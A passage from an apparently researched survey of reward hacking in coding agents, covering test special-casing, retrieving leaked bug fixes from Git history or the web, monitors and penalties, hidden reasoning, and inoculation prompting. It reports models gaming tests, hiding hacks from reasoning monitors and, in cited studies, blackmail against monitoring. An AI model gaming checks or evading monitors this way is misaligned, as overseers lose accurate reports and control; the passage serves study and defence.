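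The forms of cheating have also changed. Sonnet 3.7 mostly returned expected values or edited tests. Opus 4 sometimes wrote code that detected which test was calling it, and by 2026 models were looking for hidden tests and grading criteria. Their developers had foreseen test-gaming in general and guarded against its known forms, but they did not foresee these new ones. The new forms also reflect greater ability, because older models could not have carried out some of them.

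A falling rate can also mean that the cheating has become harder to detect. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misconduct increased in some scenarios and stayed at zero in others. The scenarios involved misconduct such as deleting incriminating files, so they provide little evidence about special-casing. They do show that a model may behave somewhat better when tested than elsewhere. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 4.5 still did at least as well as earlier models with the signals suppressed.

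METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, reasoning that OpenAI's methods would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. It praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, and said it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested. Sol may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized them without mentioning it.

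Google has since seen cheating become less visible, as Baker and colleagues had warned. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The report analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

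## Leaked bug fixes in Qwen's coding environments

A better test can expose special-cased code because the code is bad. But a coding agent can also pass its tests by finding and copying a fix that a human programmer published years ago. The copied code works, so it passes hidden tests too, and only the record of how the agent got it shows that the agent did not solve the problem. The Qwen Team, which develops AI models at the Chinese company Alibaba, set up several guards against this shortcut and described how its agents behaved afterward.

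### Why the answer is within reach

Training a coding agent takes a great many tasks that a computer can score. As the Qwen Team explained in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), it makes many of them from GitHub, where programmers share code. The team starts with a pull request, a set of changes that somebody submitted to fix a reported bug. It separates the repair from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its earlier, broken state. An AI agent then builds an environment in which the project runs and writes the scoring script, which must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. (Some of these building agents took shortcuts of their own, and the team had to filter out scripts that did not work as checks.)

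Somebody has already fixed each of these bugs, so the fix is on the project's GitHub page and in later releases of the software. It may also be in the version history that comes with the project's files.

That history is hard to clean. Programmers track changes with Git, which saves snapshots, called commits, of a project. Branches and tags are names that point to particular commits. Deleting a name or moving the project back to an older commit leaves the later commits in storage until Git deletes them, and by default Git keeps recent ones. A project restored to its 2019 state can therefore still contain a bug fix from 2020.

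### The leak in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding models, has 2,294 tasks of this kind from 12 Python projects. Its setup scripts downloaded each project with its full history, reset the files to the version before the fix, and deleted the saved link to GitHub. The benchmark's developers believed this hid the later commits.

In July 2025, an engineer at the research group Epoch AI was packaging SWE-bench's environments for public use and noticed that a model could still reach later commits through version tags, or by recovering commits that no branch or tag pointed to. The engineer thought this was unlikely to be a problem yet but could become one with future models. Epoch AI left the later history in because its packages had to match what the original scripts produced.

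Later that year, users reported that agents were reading future commits. One report was about Claude 4, which Anthropic had released in May. The engineer had correctly identified this shortcut but expected agents to start using it later than they did.

The behavior was still rare. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the results of a search of its own test logs. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed future commits, but never the fix for the bug it was working on. CAISI had left network access on so that agents could install software, and OpenAI's o3 used it to read a newer version of the code in 2 of 498 tasks.

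SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later commits from their environments, but not everyone who built similar benchmarks did the same. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company Datacurve found full project histories in the environments of SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test. Most models did not use these histories, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed.

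A leak in a test inflates a model's score, but in a training environment, exploiting the leak also earns reward, so training can reinforce that behavior.

### The first two guards

By early 2026, the Qwen Team knew about the SWE-bench leak. When the team trained the software-engineering version of Qwen3-Coder-Next, it removed branches, tags and saved links to GitHub from the projects. Later in training, the agents found new ways to look for the bug fixes. Some tried to reconnect the project to GitHub, and others downloaded its history again.

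The Qwen Team thought that nobody had reported this before. CAISI had described o3 fetching newer code from GitHub a few months earlier, but that was in a test. The Qwen Team's agents learned to do it during training, as they became more capable.

Cutting off the network would have closed these routes, but the team considered that unreasonable because agents need the network to set up their environments, read documentation and install packages. A model trained entirely offline also gets no practice looking things up, which users will want it to do.

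The team instead added a rule that blocked any action containing both a link to a code repository and a word associated with network tools. When the rule blocked an action, the agent received a message saying what was prohibited. After inspecting attempts by hand, the team reported that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated." It gave no figures for the inspection, so the rate could have been zero or just low.

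The rule as described was also too narrow to stop an agent from installing a newer release of the software it was supposed to repair and reading the corrected code there, since this doesn't require a link to the repository. CAISI had already seen o3 do this. The Qwen Team would probably have noticed if its agents had done so often.

### What still paid after the cleanup

The team was less confident in June, when it published *The Verification Horizon* (2026). By then it was removing every commit made after the pull request and disabling the network for tasks that did not need it. The team wrote that these measures were not enough on their own, because as agents improve, they may discover shortcuts that people find hard to anticipate.

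To see which shortcuts still worked, the team reviewed attempts by another model, Qwen-Turbo, on its training tasks. The model passed the tests in 59.99% of all attempts. The table shows how often it passed when it did something suspicious.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
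| Tampering with the tests' expected answers | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the testing software | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Writing a patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Cleaning the histories seems to have removed the benefit of searching them, but the agent still searched them in a fifth of its attempts. Some of these searches may have been ordinary work, since programmers read old commits too.

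Retrieving the solution was much rarer than searching the history but much more successful, and it accounted for about 5% of all passes. In a simplified update where the push on a behavior equals its frequency times its advantage, retrieval gets 0.0432 × 0.1235, or about +0.005, and searching the history gets 0.2111 × −0.0344, or about −0.007. Training would therefore tend to strengthen retrieval and weaken searching, both slowly.

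These figures average over easy and hard tasks, so the advantage of retrieval is hard to measure from them. If the agent looked for the solution mainly when it was stuck, its honest attempts at those tasks would have passed less than 59.99% of the time, and the real advantage would be larger than 12 points.

Faulty tasks can further increase the advantage of copying a leaked fix, as they do for special-casing. The team found tests that expected a typo from the original fix, and instructions that referred to private discussions the agent could not see. To make the reward more accurate, the team built an AI judge to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. The filter should also remove some of the tasks where copying helps most.

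### A monitor with a growing list

The team next monitored the whole attempt instead of blocking particular actions. The monitor checked the agent's commands, network connections, Git use, final patch, and the files it opened and edited against a list of patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged repair. Each entry specified the evidence to look for, what might have leaked, and how to respond. When an attempt matched a high-risk pattern, the team penalized individual tokens, the small pieces of text the model generates, to reduce the reward for the shortcut.

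The list grew during training. After each interval, the team sampled recent attempts, favoring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI reviewer searched them for new shortcuts, and the team added only those that kept recurring. Like OpenAI's monitor, this guard could work without anyone predicting every shortcut.

The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. The last row of this table is the sum of the two rows above it.

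| Average over the three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model passed the tests less often, so a developer who compared only total scores would have chosen the model that copied. In the run without the monitor, the share of clean solutions fell sharply late in training, while test scores could stay high.

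The rise in clean solutions from 40.22% to 60.53% probably overstates the improvement in programming skill, because a copied fix counts against the unmonitored model even if the model could have written one itself. Among attempts that did not trigger the monitor, the unmonitored model passed about 65% and the monitored model about 61%. This comparison may favor the unmonitored model, which could have copied fixes for its hardest problems and so removed them from the count. Most likely, the monitored model wrote its own fixes for many bugs where the unmonitored model would have copied one.

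A more serious problem is that the same monitor supplied the training penalty and measured the result. An agent that found a route missing from the list would escape the penalty in training and then count as clean in the evaluation, so the true rate of copying could be higher than 1.31%. Still, this monitor is harder to evade than the monitor of written reasoning that OpenAI's model learned to get around, because it examined actions, and downloading a fix requires one.

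The first report is about Qwen3-Coder-Next and the second about Qwen-Turbo, and the later experiment had no comparison with the rule-based blocker. Their figures also measure different things. The 4.32% figure covers one behavior on training tasks, while the 37.76% figure covers anything that triggered the monitor on public benchmarks. The two reports therefore don't show that the Qwen Team eliminated copying and then saw it return, or that copying rose from 4.32% to 37.76%.

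### Searching for leaks before training

The Chinese company Xiaomi met the same problem and put more of its effort into the environments. In January, an appendix to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) recorded reward hacking on SWE-bench. In October, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) described a larger set of guards.

The model tended to reward hack in Xiaomi's early experiments, so the team turned some cases of this into examples where the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises the step where it went wrong and continues with the actual task. The team added these examples to the training before reinforcement learning.

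It then removed later commits, leftover patches, build logs and any compiled files that could reveal the repair. It cut the environments off from the network but kept the outside software each project needed, so agents could rebuild the project offline. This answers part of the Qwen Team's objection to disabling the network. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar testing setup, with the necessary software preinstalled and no network access. Neither setup lets an agent consult documentation online.

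Next, Xiaomi had a separate "hack agent" attack the environments. The team gave it examples of known leaks and told it to look for others. It found many that the team had neither seen in training nor covered in its cleanup. The team fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

During training, an AI grader set the reward for confirmed copying to zero. Xiaomi used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so a zero can discourage copying. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass honestly and one passes by copying. If the grader misses the copy, the average reward is 5/16 and the copied attempt has an advantage of +0.69. If the grader catches it, the average is 4/16 and its advantage is −0.25, so training makes copying less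 likely. But if no attempt passes honestly and the grader catches the only copy, every attempt earns zero and the rewards don't discourage copying.

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run for both model sizes. Several guards were active at once and there was no comparison run without them, so each guard's contribution can't be determined. The evidence is clearest for the hack agent, because it found leaks that people had missed, and did so before training could reward the model for using them.

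### How much the leaks were worth

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain described an audit that the coding company Cursor carried out in June 2026. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which had passed. It judged that 63% of the passing attempts had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

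Looking up the repair online was far more common (57% of all attempts) than finding it in the project's history (9%). Cursor's copies of the environments were older than the SWE-bench fix.

Cursor then closed both routes by replacing each project's history with a single commit and blocking network access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

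Opus's score fell by a surprisingly small 14 points when Cursor removed the answers. If Opus had retrieved the repair in 63% of its successes, those successes accounted for about 55 points of its original score. By a rough calculation, it could solve about three-quarters of those problems without help. Agents evidently copy repairs they could have written, perhaps because copying is quicker or more certain.

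This also means that a small drop in score does not rule out copying. Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on the sealed version of SWE-bench Pro, although Datacurve had found it reading future commits in more than 12% of reviewed attempts. The sealed scores may also be slightly too high, since an agent with access to package sources might be able to install a newer release and read the fix there.

Cursor's test would be a useful check on the Qwen monitor. If the monitored Qwen-Turbo still scored about 61% in sealed environments, its clean solutions would probably be honest. A large drop would suggest that the model had found routes to the leaked fixes that the monitor did not detect.

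### Did leaky training teach the habit?

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) examined what models do when there is no answer to find. Gui gave eight models from five Chinese developers the same tools and instructions, and ran each model three times on each of 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. The models could read files but not change them, and the environments had no network access or future commits.

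Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway. Models typically began by working on the task itself and started searching for the answer when they got stuck. They looked for later commits under the project's named branches, then in Git's underlying storage, and then elsewhere on the computer. All but two tasks drew an attempt from at least one of the eight models. Those two were among the tasks with the least variable rewards, which Gui treats as a sign that they were easier. Some of the milder actions that Gui counts, such as listing installed libraries, could be normal work on a large project.

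MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one of the eight, made such attempts on at least four of the 20 tasks, including searches for deleted commits. This is consistent with Xiaomi's figure of less than 2%, because Xiaomi counted confirmed hacks and Gui counted attempts that could not succeed. But it suggests that Xiaomi's guards kept copying from succeeding without fully removing the tendency to try. Gui also cites a post by the testing company Vals.ai. According to its title, two-thirds of MiMo v2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. That is hard to reconcile with Xiaomi's screening, unless Vals.ai looked at different tasks or at leaks that the hack agent could not use.

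Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in leaky training environments and that it is not a sign of intelligence. The experiment provides some support for this. Different models used similar sequences of commands and kept searching even when it was useless, as one would expect from a habit that had worked before. But Gui did not examine any training data or compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

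The Qwen experiment is better evidence that training affects the habit. The same model triggered the monitor in 37.76% of attempts after ordinary training and in 1.31% after training with penalties. Successes that relied on shortcuts also became more common as the unmonitored run continued. These results show that rewards can strengthen or suppress copying, but not that leaks created the tendency. The model could have learned it from human programmers, who often check whether someone has already fixed a bug.

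A model's intelligence, or at least its persistence, also seems to matter. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain found that sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.8's score by between 3.8 and 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings, but by 8.2 and 9.1 points at the two highest. Leaky training alone cannot easily explain a difference between settings of the same model. Models also search for answers outside code repositories. Rogero recounts an Anthropic study in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times.

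Whether a habit learned on leaky tasks carries over to new ones may depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a tendency to hack coding problems generalized much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. Gui tested neither family because GPT models did not work with the software and it was unclear which Qwen versions the cloud services were running.

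Gui also tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the only action flagged was inspecting installed packages in a task about the build system, which was part of the job. Gui concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor had caught the same model retrieving fixes in 63% of its successes. Cursor left the network open and let the model edit files, while Gui did neither, and Jain notes that the wording of the prompt affects how often models hack. Testing a model in a sealed environment evidently does not show how it will behave when the answer is available.

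One could test Gui's explanation directly by training two copies of one model, one on tasks with leaks and the other on the same tasks without them, and then putting both in an environment like Gui's. If only the copy trained with leaks searched for answers, leaky training would be the cause. If both did, removing the leaks would make the searches fail but would not stop agents from trying them.

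## Controlled tests of monitors, filters and instructions

Researchers can learn what a monitor, filter or instruction does by training copies of one model that differ only in that safeguard. This is practical when the model is small and the researchers plant the exploit themselves. Because they know what to look for, they can also count hacks with a check that is not used in training, which was not possible with the Qwen Team's production monitor.

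### Monitors with known error rates

In December 2025, a team that began its work in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, published an experiment of this kind. The team trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each problem included the name of the function that would run the tests. The team did not tell the model that if it wrote its own function with that name, its version would replace the real one and could pass any solution.

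Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 attempts, so at first a hack would have turned up about once every four steps. This was often enough for the model to learn the hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run the team observed. By the end of training, it hacked on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the function. The team had varied the function's name for this test, so the model had not just memorized one name.

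The team then compared two ways of using a monitor. A *penalty* took away the 3 points that a flagged answer had earned for passing, leaving it half a point for correct formatting. *Screening* left flagged answers out of the update. The team tried both methods with three monitors: a perfect monitor that had access to the real test results, a *probe* (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity), and Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge. It ran each combination three times.

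| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs learned to hack |

With the perfect monitor, both methods also produced models that were better at programming than models trained in an environment without the loophole. The team had not expected this result and could not fully explain it.

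Screening let a little hacking through even when the monitor made no mistakes. Answers that solved the problem and also replaced the test function did not count as hacks, so they kept their reward and became more common. Training therefore still reinforced replacing the function, which is most of what a hack involves. A penalty counteracts this by discouraging replacement whenever the answer is wrong.

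To imitate a less reliable monitor, the team reversed some of the perfect monitor's verdicts at random. With 10% reversed and a penalty in place, one run of three learned to hack, and the average rate was 15%. The reward arithmetic shows how this can happen. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of hacks and the penalty is $P$, a hack earns on average

$$\bar R_{\text{hack}}=3.5-dP.$$

With $d=0.9$ and $P=3$, a hack earns 0.8 points on average, while most wrong answers earn 0.5, so on a problem the model can't solve honestly, hacking still earns more than failing. To reverse this, the penalty would have to exceed $3/d$, which is 3.33 points for a monitor that catches 90% of hacks and 4.29 for one that catches 70%. On problems the model often solves, 0.8 is below its average reward and the update discourages hacking, which may be why the other two runs stayed free of hacking. In the run that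 failed, the monitor missed a few hacks at around step 50, and by step 100 hacks made up about 20% of attempts.

A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it prevented hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged only about half of the training attempts correctly, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, so most of its mistakes were false alarms. These did not let the hack spread, but they penalized honest work, and the model learned less programming. The probe was 80% accurate during training, and no run learned the hack when the probe was paired with a penalty, a better result than with the monitor with 90% accuracy. The team suggests that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking.

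In the runs where the model learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one run, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long answers. This looks like the beginning of the evasion that OpenAI saw when it trained a model against a monitor of its written reasoning, but the team had too few runs to be sure.

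The experiment covers one loophole and one small model with its written reasoning switched off. Most runs ended with a hacking rate either near zero or between 40% and 60%, so a single run could easily have given the wrong impression of how well a guard worked. One person who later ran the published code without any guard reported almost no hacking, and the team could not tell why from the description alone.

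### Filters and the reasoning they leave behind

A developer can also filter a fixed set of examples before training on them. Ariana Azarbal's *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes a model that special-cased its tests more often after being trained only on honest answers.

The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the problems were simple programming exercises with tests. One test in each exercise was wrong, so only special-cased code could pass them all. Azarbal first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased in 28% of its answers. Azarbal then sampled ten answers to each problem and discarded the special-cased ones, leaving only honest answers. Finally, Azarbal trained the model on these answers and the reasoning that led to them, but without the instruction that had encouraged special-casing.

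On new exercises of the same kind, the retrained model special-cased significantly more often than the baseline. When training used the same prompt as answer generation, special-casing fell, as expected.

The proposed explanation is that the filter checked only the final answers, while the instruction had also affected the reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages in the filtered data mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one of them is wrong. One passage discusses adding conditions to get around the incorrect expected values, but the code that follows is correct. Training on this text makes the whole passage more likely, including the part about getting around the tests. On another problem, the model may produce the same reasoning and then write code that follows it. For the same reason, the pointless hop in the coin game gets as much credit as the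 necessary jump.

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text has no visible connection to the trait, an effect called *subliminal learning*. It seems to depend on the two models sharing an origin, so Azarbal trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Afterward, GPT-4o special-cased more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already did it often, special-cased less. But every model special-cased more after training with the changed prompt than after ordinary training on honest answers, so subliminal learning is probably not the whole explanation. A reader commenting on the post proposed the most direct test, training on the answers without their reasoning, and guessed that most of the effect would disappear. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable but had not run it.

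Another reader doubted that the data were clean, since an AI judge had done much of the filtering. Azarbal replied that there were only 146 examples, and that a manual search had found two or three special-cased answers the judge had missed, which Azarbal removed. The effect had also appeared in an earlier multiple-choice version, where no judge was needed to tell an honest answer from a special-cased one. Leftover hacks are therefore an unlikely explanation, though it would be better to have a second team check the data.

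Hacks left in the training examples are a reasonable worry, because a small number can have a large effect later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced when it could not find a solution. The filter missed them because it relied on the same check they had fooled.

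The researchers trained smaller models to imitate these examples (*supervised fine-tuning*) and then used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate rose from almost zero to 96% during reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning, the rate stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other guard they tried.

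Filtering out hacks worked here but failed for Azarbal. A likely reason is that nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, so its honest solutions probably contained little reasoning about cheating. GPT-4o-mini had been told to special-case, and traces of this remained after the filter removed every answer that special-cased. Neither team tested this explanation. Azarbal and colleagues later used the effect in a method called *recontextualization*, which generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and then trains on them under a more tolerant prompt.

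### Telling the model not to

A developer can also forbid the shortcut, and tests have found that the wording of the request matters. METR's earlier comparison, from 2025, suggested that forbidding the shortcut accomplishes little, since o3 cheated in most attempts however METR worded the request. That result concerned one finished model on one kind of task.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a test with Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle. The researchers planted a hidden copy of the solution and a bug in the rules of each game. They gave five models three types of prompt: the rules alone, an instruction to follow them strictly, and an explicit ban on hacking. All five hacked less as the wording became stricter, though the researchers had expected a larger effect. Each model played only 30 games with each type of prompt, so the rate for each combination is a rough estimate.

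A ban can also fail with many agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Every prompt ended with a rule against special-casing or bypassing tests, but reward hacking still emerged and spread among the agents.

These tests used models that had finished training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead put instructions about hacking into the training prompt. They trained four open models (two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B) for 500 steps on 1,461 difficult programming tasks. Every version of the prompt described three ways to make failing tests appear to pass. Depending on the version, the researchers then asked for hacking, allowed it, said nothing more about it, called it undesirable, or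 added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it. They identified real solutions with a separate, stricter check that blocked all three exploits.

All four models learned to hack under all five prompts. Test scores rose, but the share of real solutions stayed near zero. The two bans delayed hacking and modestly reduced it.

The update rule would lead us to expect a delay, because a ban makes the model try the hack less often but doesn't change the reward. Suppose a model never solves a task honestly and earns 1 point for a hack. With the simplified update used earlier for the coin game, a model that starts out hacking 1% of the time needs about 55 updates to reach 50%. If a ban cuts the starting rate to 0.1%, the model needs about 500. A ban could prevent the hack entirely if it made attempts so rare that none occurred during the run, or if the run stopped early enough. Hu and colleagues'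 tasks were a hard test for bans because the models could solve almost none of them honestly. Their prompts also described exactly which exploits to avoid, and a model without that description might have taken longer to find them.

In some models, the bans also changed how often the model's written reasoning acknowledged the exploit in its code. Hu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether it did. The table shows the share of confirmed hacks that the reasoning acknowledged.

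| Model | No instruction about hacking | Hacking called undesirable | Hacking called misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 4.3% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0% | 88.6% | 89.9% |

The smaller Qwen model went from nearly always acknowledging its hacks to almost never doing so. When it didn't acknowledge a hack, it either left the exploit out of its reasoning or described it as legitimate, sometimes as a way to prevent reward hacking. It still identified the exploits correctly when asked about them in general. For a model like this, a ban would make a monitor that reads the reasoning much less useful. The effect depends heavily on the model, since Gemma stayed mostly open about its hacks and the larger Qwen model had hidden them even without a ban.

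Khalifa and colleagues had more success suppressing the hack with bans. They added one of two bans to the training prompt of the Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned from the contaminated examples. Hacking fell below 20% with either ban, faster than with penalties. However, the model stopped solving puzzles altogether with the stricter ban and solved only about 40% with the milder one. With penalties, its honest performance recovered and kept improving. The effect of the penalties also carried over to ordinary programming problems, where the largest penalty cut the hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

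### Permitting the hack to contain the damage

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer states in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable, rather than banning it, because they expect some hacking to get past every guard. They remove this permission before people use the model.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack exploitable coding environments during training went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine oversight. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to general misbehavior *emergent misalignment*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues: preventing the hacking,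 giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny describe inoculation prompting as the most reliable.

Inoculation does not change the reward, so training still selects the proxy, but the model learns it under a prompt that permits it. Without that permission, the model repeatedly earns reward for doing something it has reason to think its developers forbid, and it may come to act like an AI that defies them, whereas with permission the same code follows the prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as cutting the link between the flawed parts of the training reward and the model's behavior in deployment, where the permission no longer appears.

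Inoculation, like a general monitor, requires the developer to expect hacking but not to know which exploit the model will find. Knowing the exploit can help prevent the hack, but inoculation is meant for exploits that nobody found in time.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and ran each condition five times. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned on a combined score of ten measures, including whether they would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. One inoculation prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behavior. Inoculated models also hacked, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

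Jose and Stastny also tested whether this message, which worked in the prompt during training, would work if the model learned it before reinforcement learning. They first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model accepted the idea when questioned and defended it in debates. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment.

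Other results are less favorable to inoculation. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models reliably learned to hack but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. The prompt that invited hacking produced the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But inoculation has little to prevent if hacking rarely leads to other misbehavior. In reply to a reader's question about the result, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

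A bigger concern is that inoculation may hide the misbehavior instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples, such as obvious lies, along with prompts that made the behavior acceptable. The models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. A developer who trains a model with a prompt permitting hacks could therefore trigger misbehavior by later using a similar prompt that forbids them. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the effect was weaker but still present when the examples came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning.

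Inoculation might also stop the hack itself once the developer removes the permission, but the evidence is mixed. Khalifa and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated hacking at test time, although the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. In the MATS team's experiment, models from some inoculated runs hacked little at test time, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking also harmed the model's programming ability the most. Even with inoculation, a model that hacks during training gets less practice at the intended task.

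### Exploits that models were slow to learn

Models sometimes fail to learn a foreseen exploit even when researchers want them to. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, wanted to study hacking as it emerged in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and put a hint about the exploit in each problem description. Across many versions of reinforcement learning, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts to solve the problem that had passed an inadequate test.

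The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

This seems to conflict with the MATS team's result, since their model was also a Qwen 3 and learned to hack in every run they observed. The exploits may explain the difference. In the MATS experiment, one trick worked on every problem, so each success made the next one more likely. EleutherAI spread its problems over 26 tricks, some of them hard, and a model that does not generalize from one trick to another has to discover each separately. Slow learning also doesn't rule out hacking in a longer run.

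*Countdown-Code* compares eight models in a single environment. Khalifa and colleagues trained each model by reinforcement learning alone and gave it the same check, which it could edit. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. Most of these six did learn to hack when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on o4-mini's examples, but Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

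So a model can learn the hack without earlier fine-tuning on it, but such fine-tuning makes a large difference. To test the effect of the share of hacks with the amount of data held constant, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Larger shares generally led to earlier hacking. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three shares, while Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the smallest share and roughly 50% with the larger ones.

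The examples also influenced which exploit a model used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked almost exclusively by disabling the check, as some of o4-mini's examples had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach. A designer who knew only that both files were editable could have predicted either exploit, but reading the fine-tuning examples would have given a better idea of which to expect.

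Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, tested what happens when a guard comes off after training. They trained a coding agent to fix bugs in real projects and blocked the commands that display a project's history, where the agent might find the published fix. An agent that tried them received a warning. For the test, they lifted the restriction on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Version of the agent | Solved with the commands blocked | Solved with them available |
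|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning too | 61.4% | 58.4% |

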